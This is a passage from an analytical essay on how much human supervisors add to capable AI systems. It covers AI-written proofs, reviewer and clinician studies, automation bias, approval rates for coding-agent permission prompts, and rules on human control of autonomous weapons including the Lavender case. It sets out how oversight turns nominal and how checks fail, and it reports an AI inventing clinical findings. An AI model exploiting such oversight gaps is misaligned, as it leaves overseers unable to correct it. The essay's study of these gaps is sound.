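Khanna, Putterman and Song picked the problem, but it was a famous one, and anyone with access to the model could have asked the same thing. Scientific American reported that two groups of researchers submitted papers on the same result on the same day, and both credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. A member of each group had heard the open question earlier that month at the Simons Institute, a research centre. If either group had never asked the model, the other would apparently still have obtained the core ideas from it, which suggests how replaceable the person asking can be. Whoever first formulated the question may have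 a better claim than either group to have shaped the answer.

A more specific request can contribute much more. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) concerns how to split a network in two by cutting links with the smallest total weight. Its author had already proved one result for networks in which every point is linked to every other, and GPT-6 Astra extended it to networks in general. A second result began when a colleague, Paweł Gawrychowski, remarked that part of an earlier algorithm of his would also work in this setting. The author wondered whether it could replace the approach other researchers had taken and asked the model to try. The model quickly wrote up a key part of the proof. Someone who had asked only for a good algorithm might have received a different one, so the suggestion was a substantive contribution, even though the model wrote the proof.

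Software development offers some evidence that goal-setting matters more widely. In data from the AI company Anthropic on its coding agent, Claude Code, success correlated with how well people understood the problem they wanted to solve, not with whether they had trained in coding. This doesn't establish that understanding caused the success, since people who understand a problem may also choose more manageable tasks. But it fits the idea that setting a goal contributes to an output to the extent that another competent person would have set a different goal and got a different result.

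The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that many people can contribute to a result without supervising anything. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of AI agents running Anthropic's model Claude spent eleven days writing a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one line that states the theorem; the human mathematical input consisted of occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

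That line determined what the other 13 million had to prove, so in one sense nothing in the project mattered more. But nobody at Anthropic had to come up with the claim, since Fermat wrote it down around 1637. Peng's instructions during the run seem to have affected the order of the work more than its content.

Peng made his larger contribution earlier, when he built the platform Prove2Me with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, which keeps a map of which theorems depend on which others. The agents used this map to decide what to prove next. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that by November, 1,000 agents running an early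 version of a newer model had reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database. This took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Specialised platforms may therefore matter less to future projects, but Prove2Me still contributed to the August proof.

Mathematicians outside Anthropic contributed more to the content than anyone at the company. The agents followed a version of Wiles's argument by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, and adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects. Wiles contributed a lot but had no authority over the run and could not have stopped it, which is the reverse of the benefits officer's position.

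### Checking the result

Khanna, Putterman and Song also verified their proof. Verifying a correct proof adds nothing to its content, but it gives other people a new reason to rely on it. A check that finds a mistake also contributes to the content, because somebody then has to change the output.

In the Fermat project, machines did most of this work too. Claude agents usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and they caught several false ones early. Lean then checked the finished proof, and a separate program confirmed that the proved theorem matched the one stated in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. A human supervisor who signed off on the result would add little assurance unless she had reason to doubt the checking software.

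Simplifying and clarifying are easier to classify, since they change the text. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, claim only this kind of contribution. David Turturean had used a research system and an unreleased Anthropic model to find the proof, which concerns the power of quantum computers. Blanc and his three co-authors worked to understand it and wrote an explanation organised around four main steps, accepting weaker numerical results than the original to make the ideas clearer. They played no part in the discovery, but their explanation may have helped readers a great deal in understanding it.

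A check provides assurance only if the person making it has some independence from the system. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could have reached the same judgment by other means from people whose judgment depends on how the system represents the world. An officer who has spent years reading the system's drafts might move from the first group to the second without noticing, because she may have learned from those drafts what a weak claim looks like. She would then tend to agree with the system even where it is wrong, so her agreement would be poor evidence that a draft is sound.

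### Credit

Authority over a work is not enough to earn credit for it in copyright, patents or scientific authorship. US copyright law requires a human author. In a January 2025 report on whether AI outputs can have copyright, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone did not give users of the technology then available enough control to make them authors of the output. Users can still claim their own creative work where it remains perceptible in the output, as well as their creative arrangement or modification of AI material. The Office uses "control" to mean control over the expression itself, so its test is close to one of substantive contribution, and an officer who only signs a finished draft does not meet it.

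US patent law requires a human inventor, and the central test is conception, which means forming "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The US Patent and Trademark Office kept this test in its November 2025 guidance, which treats AI systems as instruments that inventors use. That guidance replaced a 2024 version, which explicitly stated that owning or overseeing an AI system does not by itself make someone an inventor of what it produces. The conception requirement also supports that conclusion.

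Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which sets four conditions for authorship. An author must contribute substantially to the design of the work or to its data and their interpretation, help to draft or critically revise the text, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the whole. These conditions require the same person to contribute to the work and be accountable for it. General supervision of a research group does not qualify anyone on its own, and an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work.

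Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argued in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* that people who use a language model cannot take full credit for good results but may still deserve blame for bad ones. The later survey about the blogger Robin, by some of the same researchers, found a similar pattern in ordinary people's judgments.

A user could deserve blame for a harmful text but no credit for a good one even if blame, like credit, depends on contribution rather than control. Releasing a harmful text without checking it is careless, and that carelessness is the user's contribution to the harm. The user is just as careless when the unchecked text turns out to be good, and carelessness doesn't earn credit.

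These explanations differ on whether to blame a user who checks as carefully as anyone could reasonably expect and still misses an error. She is to blame if blame depends on control, but not if it depends on carelessness. The survey does not settle which explanation is right, because Robin only skimmed the post. The case of Khanna, Putterman and Song would be a better test. They disclaimed the main ideas of their paper but say they verified it carefully, so if it had contained a subtle mistake, readers would have had to decide whether to blame them.

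## How much supervisors of capable AI systems add

A reviewer may change very few of an AI system's outputs, and some of her changes may make them worse. To measure what she adds, researchers have to compare the system's outputs before and after her review. Many experiments instead compare people working with and without AI help. Those comparisons can help a hospital decide whether to buy a system, but they don't measure what the doctor adds to it.

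### How large a share people take

The entropy measure predicts how much an ideal operator would contribute. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students play factory quality inspectors to see what real people do. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and decided whether it was intact or defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the two kinds overlapped in length. A red or green square showed an automated system's verdict. Half the students had items that were fairly easy to tell apart (a sensitivity, d′, of 2.3), and half had items that were hard to tell apart (d′ = 1). Every student completed 100 trials with a good system (d′ = 2.3) and 100 with a poor one (d′ = 1).

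| Student | System | Ideal human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Good | 47% | 60% |
| Weak | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Good | 12% | 46% |

The prediction failed badly only for weak students paired with a good system, who took almost four times the ideal share. This pairing is also the most like a person supervising a very capable AI. These students would have done better to copy the system. With it, they reached a sensitivity of 2.0 (roughly 84 per cent of items right), while the system alone reached 2.3 (roughly 87 per cent). A second experiment with 30 students repeated this pairing and measured a share of 43 per cent.

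The weak students overrated their ability compared with the system's, but they were better at judging how much they had contributed. After working with each system, students rated their own contribution from 1 to 7. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the average ratings rose and fell with the measured shares (a correlation of 0.94). Because a rating out of 7 doesn't convert into a percentage, the experiments can't show whether students overestimated their contribution overall.

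Students also rated how much they agreed that a human aided by the system "remains responsible" for the classification. Weak students with the good system rated their own contribution at only 2.5, but their agreement averaged 4.3. With the poor system, agreement averaged about 5.9. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the students seem to have thought that a smaller contribution reduced a person's responsibility without removing it.

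### AI alone against AI with a reviewer

Older research found a similar pattern across many tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's systems existed. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

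When people did better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people got 81 per cent right, the AI 73 and the two together 90. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 per cent right, the AI 73 and the two together 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, improving the AI would increase the number of tasks in which adding a person lowers performance.

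Medical trials of newer models have mostly produced results similar to those for the hotel reviews. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 for those without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later randomised trials in which AI improved physicians' performance, but physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

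*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; expanded 2026) examined more closely how physicians used AI help. In the study, 101 American generalists each wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI raised their scores, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Physicians who used an AI chat sent it only 1.8 messages per case on average, and they often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Combining what they wrote themselves with everything GPT-5.4 suggested would have scored higher than either their own plans or GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The physicians had something to add to GPT-5.4's suggestions, but they lost more by leaving some of those suggestions out.

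Those physicians were writing plans with help, whereas the benefits officer reviews finished drafts. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a situation closer to hers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Over the 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

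It follows from the paper's counts that the system alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent. If its answers had been drafts and the physicians' final answers the reviewed versions, the review would have removed 31 of the system's 92 errors and introduced 67 new ones. These physicians had a large influence on the answers, and a hospital would have got more right answers by signing the drafts unread. (They answered exam questions, so they had no patient to examine and no chart to look up.)

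### Automation bias

Those physicians lost most by sticking to their own wrong answers. Automation bias is the opposite mistake, a tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. A person may follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. This differs from the rational rubber-stamping in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the principal stops checking because it isn't worth the effort. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, offers one explanation for automation bias. People feel less responsible for a task they share with colleagues, and the same seems to happen when they share it with a machine.

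*From model failure to system harm* reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which advice from a deliberately biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce this drop.

Citations can make the problem worse. In the dermatology study, physicians who had been right at first kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the system was wrong. When they thought none of its citations supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and a physician who was already wavering may have read the citations more generously. Still, the results are a warning for the officer who signs no refusal unless it cites a page, because that rule protects the claimant only if the officer checks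 that the page supports the refusal.

### What an approval rate proves

The clearest field data on gates come from coding agents, which often ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent.

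A user who approves 97 per cent of an AI agent's requests may be supervising it very well or not at all. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A careful user refuses those 30, while a careless user who refuses 30 at random stops, on average, about one harmful request. Both approve 97 per cent, so their approval rates must be supplemented with the share of harmful requests each refuses. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, though it also thinks that reviewing them can become a habit.

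A comparison with some other safeguard is more informative. In auto mode, software decides whether to allow most actions, and Anthropic found that this matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. On those measures, manual approval gave no more protection than the software. Anthropic has an interest in this result, since business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, and the result depends heavily on which measures it chose. Making auto mode the default also moves many users from in the loop to on the loop. They can still interrupt the agent, and in the earlier study experienced users did so slightly more often than new ones, even though they approved fewer steps individually.

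### The price of attention

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which concludes that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI gets more reliable. An organisation might then sensibly delay adopting the better AI, use it without a reviewer and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey and colleagues, using a different argument, also concluded that an organisation might sensibly choose the less reliable system.

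The bonus needed to get the officer to read files properly can rise as drafts become more accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values the effort of reading a file properly at $5, and that the agency can observe only whether each decision turns out to be right. It pays her a bonus for every right decision. If an unread draft is wrong with probability p, and reading always catches the error, then reading raises her chance of a bonus by p. The bonus must therefore be at least $5/p. That is $250 if one draft in 50 is wrong, and $5,000 if one in 1,000 is wrong. The agency would owe the $5,000 on nearly every file, because nearly every decision is right.

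No agency would pay that. An agency could do much better by planting known errors in one file in 50 and paying her $250 for each one she catches, which would cost about $5 a file however good the system became. This works only if she can't tell planted errors from real ones and the planted errors are the kinds the system actually makes.

People also stay attentive for reasons other than money. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, spent three months with eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. New interface features that let them filter conversations and share interesting ones with each other made the work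 more stimulating and sociable. They still doubted that they were useful, and reasonably so, because the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. A study of eight tutors on one course can't show how common this is, but supervisors who never learn what their corrections achieve also have little chance to get better at making them.

### Checking how the work was done

So far "right" and "wrong" have referred to final outputs, but Passi and Singh's fieldwork in the computational biology laboratory shows that an agent can reach an acceptable result by an unacceptable method. They describe three ways to supervise an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering it beforehand.

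Auditing caught an error that a check of the output would have missed. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists found the fault only when they examined the agent's method. The same method could have given a badly wrong answer on another set of flies. Such audits can be laborious. In another study that Passi and Singh discuss, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

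Live monitoring relies on quick signs that something is wrong. A fly's left and right legs alternate when it walks, so the laboratory's lead researcher first checked that the two lines on a graph alternated too. But some errors don't show up in such checks. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph would still look plausible.

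Steering gives the supervisor the most influence over the method, and the laboratory's scientists disagreed about how much of it to use. A detailed prompt could specify the intermediate steps and supply helpful code, but one scientist worried that it might "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent. Providing a solution this way is a problem in a benchmark, but it would be a substantive contribution by a supervisor. However, these scientists were studying the agents' failures, so they had more time and reason to look for them than most supervisors do.

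### When a supervisor adds something

Supervisors most reliably improve an AI system's work when they have information it lacks. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed 107 real patients' records with or without AMIE, an experimental medical AI. AMIE worked from written reports, while the cardiologists could also see the original scans and traces. In one case, two measurements of a patient's heart function disagreed, and AMIE concluded that one must be wrong. A cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the two tests. AMIE had no access to that information, so reading its reports more carefully would not have helped.

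The cardiologists also caught findings that AMIE had made up, and AMIE often corrected itself when they challenged it. Specialists who didn't know which assessments had used AI found clinically significant errors in 13.1 per cent of the assisted assessments and 24.3 per cent of the unassisted ones. The trial doesn't show whether the cardiologists improved on AMIE overall, because it did not score AMIE alone. A benefits officer who telephones a claimant might similarly learn something that isn't in the file.

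A reviewer with no extra information can still help if she makes different mistakes from the system. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two humans and 5.1 per cent for a human and an AI. A third AI reviewer is therefore likely to repeat more of what the first two said than a human would. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 49.4 per cent of committee members at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0 per cent disagreed. But 46.6 per cent thought that it had found problems a human would have struggled to catch.

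A second AI system can provide some of this independence. Wu and colleagues found that AI systems gave better medical advice, by an average of 2.6 percentage points, when one model reviewed another's work than when a model reviewed its own. A human reviewer therefore has to offer something that a second AI system would not.

It also helps to send people the right cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters were much less accurate than an AI at judging whether statements were correct. Yet a hybrid that used the human ratings where the AI was less confident was more accurate than the AI alone, with odds of a correct rating about 1.5 times as high. Of the kinds of AI assistance tested on the cases left to people, only showing them search results and evidence significantly improved their accuracy. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that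 supplied citations to people checking whether a court should rule against a defendant who never responded. Across 204 paired comparisons, people were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and over 25 per cent faster with the assistant, although these comparisons do not show how it would have done alone.

A supervisor is thus likely to add something if she has information or habits of judgment that the system lacks, enough skill to know when to prefer her own view, and enough time and reason to apply that skill to the cases most likely to be wrong. The benefits officer's job meets few of these conditions, but the agency could change that without hiring anyone. She has about 500 minutes a day. If the system issued 180 of its 200 drafts without her and she took the other 20, she would have 25 minutes for each, enough to read the key documents and telephone some claimants. Most of the 20 should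 be files on which the system is unsure, and a few should be chosen at random, because the system can be wrong even when it is confident. She would no longer be able to stop a wrong decision for most claimants, but she would probably contribute more to the decisions as a whole.

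## Rules on human control of weapons

Since 2014, governments have argued over whether international law should regulate human control of weapons that select their own targets, and what it should require of the person in charge. A benefits agency, by contrast, can decide for itself how many files its officer should read.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, already requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that they are not attacking civilians or civilian objects. They must also refrain from an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. People have these duties because they control the attack, but they must do some work to meet them. A commander who approved a target without checking it would arguably break the rule even if the target turned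 out to be lawful. The article does not mention machines, so the dispute is about how much of the verifying and weighing a commander may leave to a machine.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36 is a British campaign group named after the article of the same Protocol that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (April 2013), the group pressed the government to explain what kind of control it meant, and called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

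The group explained the phrase in a memorandum for diplomats that November. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has come up as a target, and how the weapon will affect the area. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

In *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (April 2016), Richard Moyes of Article 36 considered an operator who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that he should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness". This operator is in the loop and has formal control, but Moyes denied that this was human control in any substantive sense. Moyes wanted predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and a framework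 of accountability.

Article 36 wants the operator to be *able* to reach a different decision on good grounds. None of this requires a substantive contribution. An operator who studied the target for an hour and then agreed with the computer would meet Moyes's standard, even though the attack would be the same as if he had pressed the button immediately.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". It does not require a human in the loop, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

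This rule governs how weapons are designed. A weapon could allow a commander to exercise judgment even if he never does, much as the benefits officer's software allows her to read every page. The word "appropriate" is also flexible. The United States told other governments in 2018 that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that human judgment means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control.

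The directive also requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The weapon must finish its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The commander therefore controls the weapon partly by deciding where and for how long it may operate.

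### What the expert group agreed

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2023, its 128 member states told their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to draft elements of a possible international instrument. The group works by consensus. Its working draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes lethal autonomous weapons as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

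Earlier drafts called for "human judgment and control". During the group's last session, which ended in September 2026, the chair changed this to "control and human judgment". The new order affects whether control, as well as judgment, has to be human. According to an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the old phrase encouraged people to read it as requiring continuing human control while the weapon operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment through the system's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. The British delegate also supported the new order and said human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be needed to keep an attack lawful.

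Canada preferred the old wording but would accept the new one. Bangladesh worried about a passage that let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", and warned that human involvement should not become "merely remote or procedural". Ireland wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds, and that it contradicted the idea of autonomy.

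The group kept the new order. According to another United Nations transcript, hours before the group adopted its report, Turkey said for the record that it understood the words "control and human judgment" to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey's reading does not bind other states, but the argument over Ireland's proposal suggests that several of them would share it.

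A week later, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report. He described a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, along with measures for exercising them. His speech is in the United Nations' transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He added that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that some states, including Russia and the United States, had insisted on weakening the text. The final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. These omissions matter for control as Article 36 understands it, because even with more time to think, a commander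 cannot foresee what an unpredictable weapon will do.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, takes a position between Article 36's and Turkey's. Its delegate told the expert group that the law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. People must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two rules that the draft lacked. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The other would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

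The ICRC still speaks of meaningful human control. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, warned states to act now to preserve it "over the use of force". Six days later its president, Spoljaric (2026, *ICRC president*), said at the UN Security Council that fighting must stay within the limits of human control, whatever weapons or technology the parties use.

### The November 2026 conference

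The expert group could only make recommendations, so the decision on whether to negotiate a treaty fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states had declared support for negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's voting members, a majority. By the conference, nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order to fire.

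The conference also worked by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The United States and other states opposed a specific mandate to negotiate such a ban, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in part in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Others had objected in September. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Turkey said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

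After a night of negotiation, the conference settled on a weaker mandate. The Swiss foreign ministry described it as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of lethal autonomous weapons, and called this a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the result disappointing and the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions may be fair, since states agreed to start drafting but did not commit to a binding text.

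Stop Killer Robots wants binding rules on control because, as it argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. Panama similarly told the expert group that human control is necessary to determine who would be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon broke the law. A state that wanted only somebody to hold responsible could appoint an officer to press the button, but Stop Killer Robots is asking for an officer who could reasonably have prevented the violation, which is harder to provide.

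### Twenty seconds

The best-known account of nominal approval in war is *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham that the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published in April 2024. Abraham's sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender, which is not itself a weapon, used surveillance data to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000.

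According to the investigation, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand early in the war and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then authorised officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the system had chosen a name. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The main check was that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in the relevant roles.

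The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement to the Guardian, denying that it uses an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own rules.

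The two accounts conflict on the rules and the practice. If analysts did examine each target independently, their approval was more than a formality. But the military's description of its directives doesn't establish that busy officers followed them, and six anonymous officers can't establish what happened throughout an army.

If the officers' account is accurate, the check added very little. Suppose that 10 names in every 100 were wrong, in line with their 90 per cent figure, and that two of those 10 led to women. Removing those two would leave eight errors among 98 names, so the error rate would fall from 10 per cent to about 8. The check could not catch the other mistakes the officers described, such as listing a man who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone. The benefits officer, at two and a half minutes a file, has more than seven times as long to decide about a payment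 as the check took.

Other people in this account contributed far more, because each of their decisions affected thousands of names. Someone decided how strong the evidence had to be before Lavender marked a man, and one officer said that the number of targets changed when the army moved that threshold. Someone else learned from the sample that about one name in ten was wrong and approved the lists anyway.

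A 20-second approval would count as a positive human action under Article 36's memorandum, but it would still fail the memorandum's standard because the officer had too little information and didn't know why the system had suggested the man. Moyes described nearly the same case.

The American directive is easier to satisfy. It counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets an operator has selected, and it sets no minimum for how much thought the operator must give to the selection. The designers could say they had allowed for human judgment, because the equipment did not prevent an officer from taking an hour to decide. The officer might still have broken the separate duty to act with appropriate care.

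The expert group's text would probably not apply to Lavender, which could suggest a target but not attack one. People flew the aircraft that carried out the attacks. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not cover Lavender for the same reason. A person can therefore have very little real control over who dies even when no autonomous weapon is involved. A weapon that could fire by itself would be harder to exempt. In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that its description of autonomous weapons depends on what a system is *capable* of doing. If so, a state could not exempt such a weapon merely by adding an approval button.

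The oldest text is the most demanding here. Article 57 applies to every attack, whatever equipment the attacker uses, and "everything feasible" is a high standard for an officer who could have taken longer. The investigation reported that the army often struck these men at home, at night, after tracking them there. That gave officers more opportunity to check than an air-defence crew has with a missile on its way. Israel has not joined the Protocol, but the ICRC regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states that have not signed. (Whether a careless approval also makes anyone a war criminal is a separate matter.)

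### Control in advance

Lavender is good evidence for a general objection to control requirements. If a person must approve each attack, an army under pressure can comply by producing approvals very quickly, and an inspector who counts them can't easily measure how much thought went into them. The rule may even do harm if it reassures the public and gives the army a junior officer to blame. Douer and Meyer reached a similar conclusion by calculating an ideal operator's share in a weapon's decisions. Singapore's missile example adds a practical difficulty, because even a conscientious operator with only a few seconds to decide may be unable to do more than agree.

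Defenders of human control reply that the person need not act at the moment of firing. According to an earlier summary by the expert group's chair, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, a commander can exercise judgment by constraining the weapon and how it is used. In practice, this means limiting the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

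Suppose a commander sends out a weapon that may attack only tanks, inside a square five kilometres wide, for 30 minutes. She first spends an hour studying the area and who lives there, and the weapon then makes 12 attacks. An officer who instead approved each attack in 20 seconds would have given all 12 a total of four minutes' thought. The commander never sees an individual target, but she has decided what the weapon can hit, and she could have drawn the square elsewhere. She has directed the weapon's work, as the agency head does when she changes how the benefits system weighs evidence, so she has made a substantive contribution as well as exercised control. A court could also examine her map and time limit more easily than it could reconstruct an officer's 20 seconds of thought.

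The reply works only if the limits on target, place and duration are narrow. An order to attack any suspected militant, anywhere in a territory, until the war ends also sets all three. Moyes argued in 2016 that a single "attack" must not cover so much ground and time that the human judgment behind it loses its meaning. The ICRC's delegate pointed out that the expert group's measures specify no maximum area or period, and that some of them require only that a user *can* impose a limit, not that the user does. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, while Egypt and the ICRC insisted that they were not optional.

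Limits set in advance also depend on the facts staying the same. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time, then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank remains a military object, so a commander can describe it in advance with much less risk. For this reason, earlier drafts proposed a restriction to objects that are military by nature, but it was gone by July 2026.

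Describing lawful targets in advance is even less reliable when the targets are people. Attacking a soldier becomes unlawful the moment he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and a civilian's sensor readings may closely resemble a fighter's. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violating the law. A commander can reasonably judge in the morning that any tank in a certain valley will be a lawful target that afternoon, but she cannot judge this of every person there. Even if a weapon is limited to a certain place and time, somebody still needs to look at each person it might target, with enough time and information to decide not to fire.

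## Commanders and accomplices in the law of war crimes

An officer who approves an attack without checking the target may breach the duty to verify it. Alessandra Spadaro points out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023) that such a breach can make the officer's state responsible but is not itself an international crime. To convict the officer, prosecutors have to prove a war crime and connect her to it, through her control over the people who committed it or through her contribution to it. They can also charge her as a joint perpetrator if her contribution gave her control.

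### Answering for a subordinate's crime

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally responsible for crimes that he neither committed nor ordered. Under Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), it applies to a military commander if:

- he was the superior of the forces that committed the crimes;
- he had effective control over them;
- he knew that they were committing the crimes or about to, or should have known in the circumstances;
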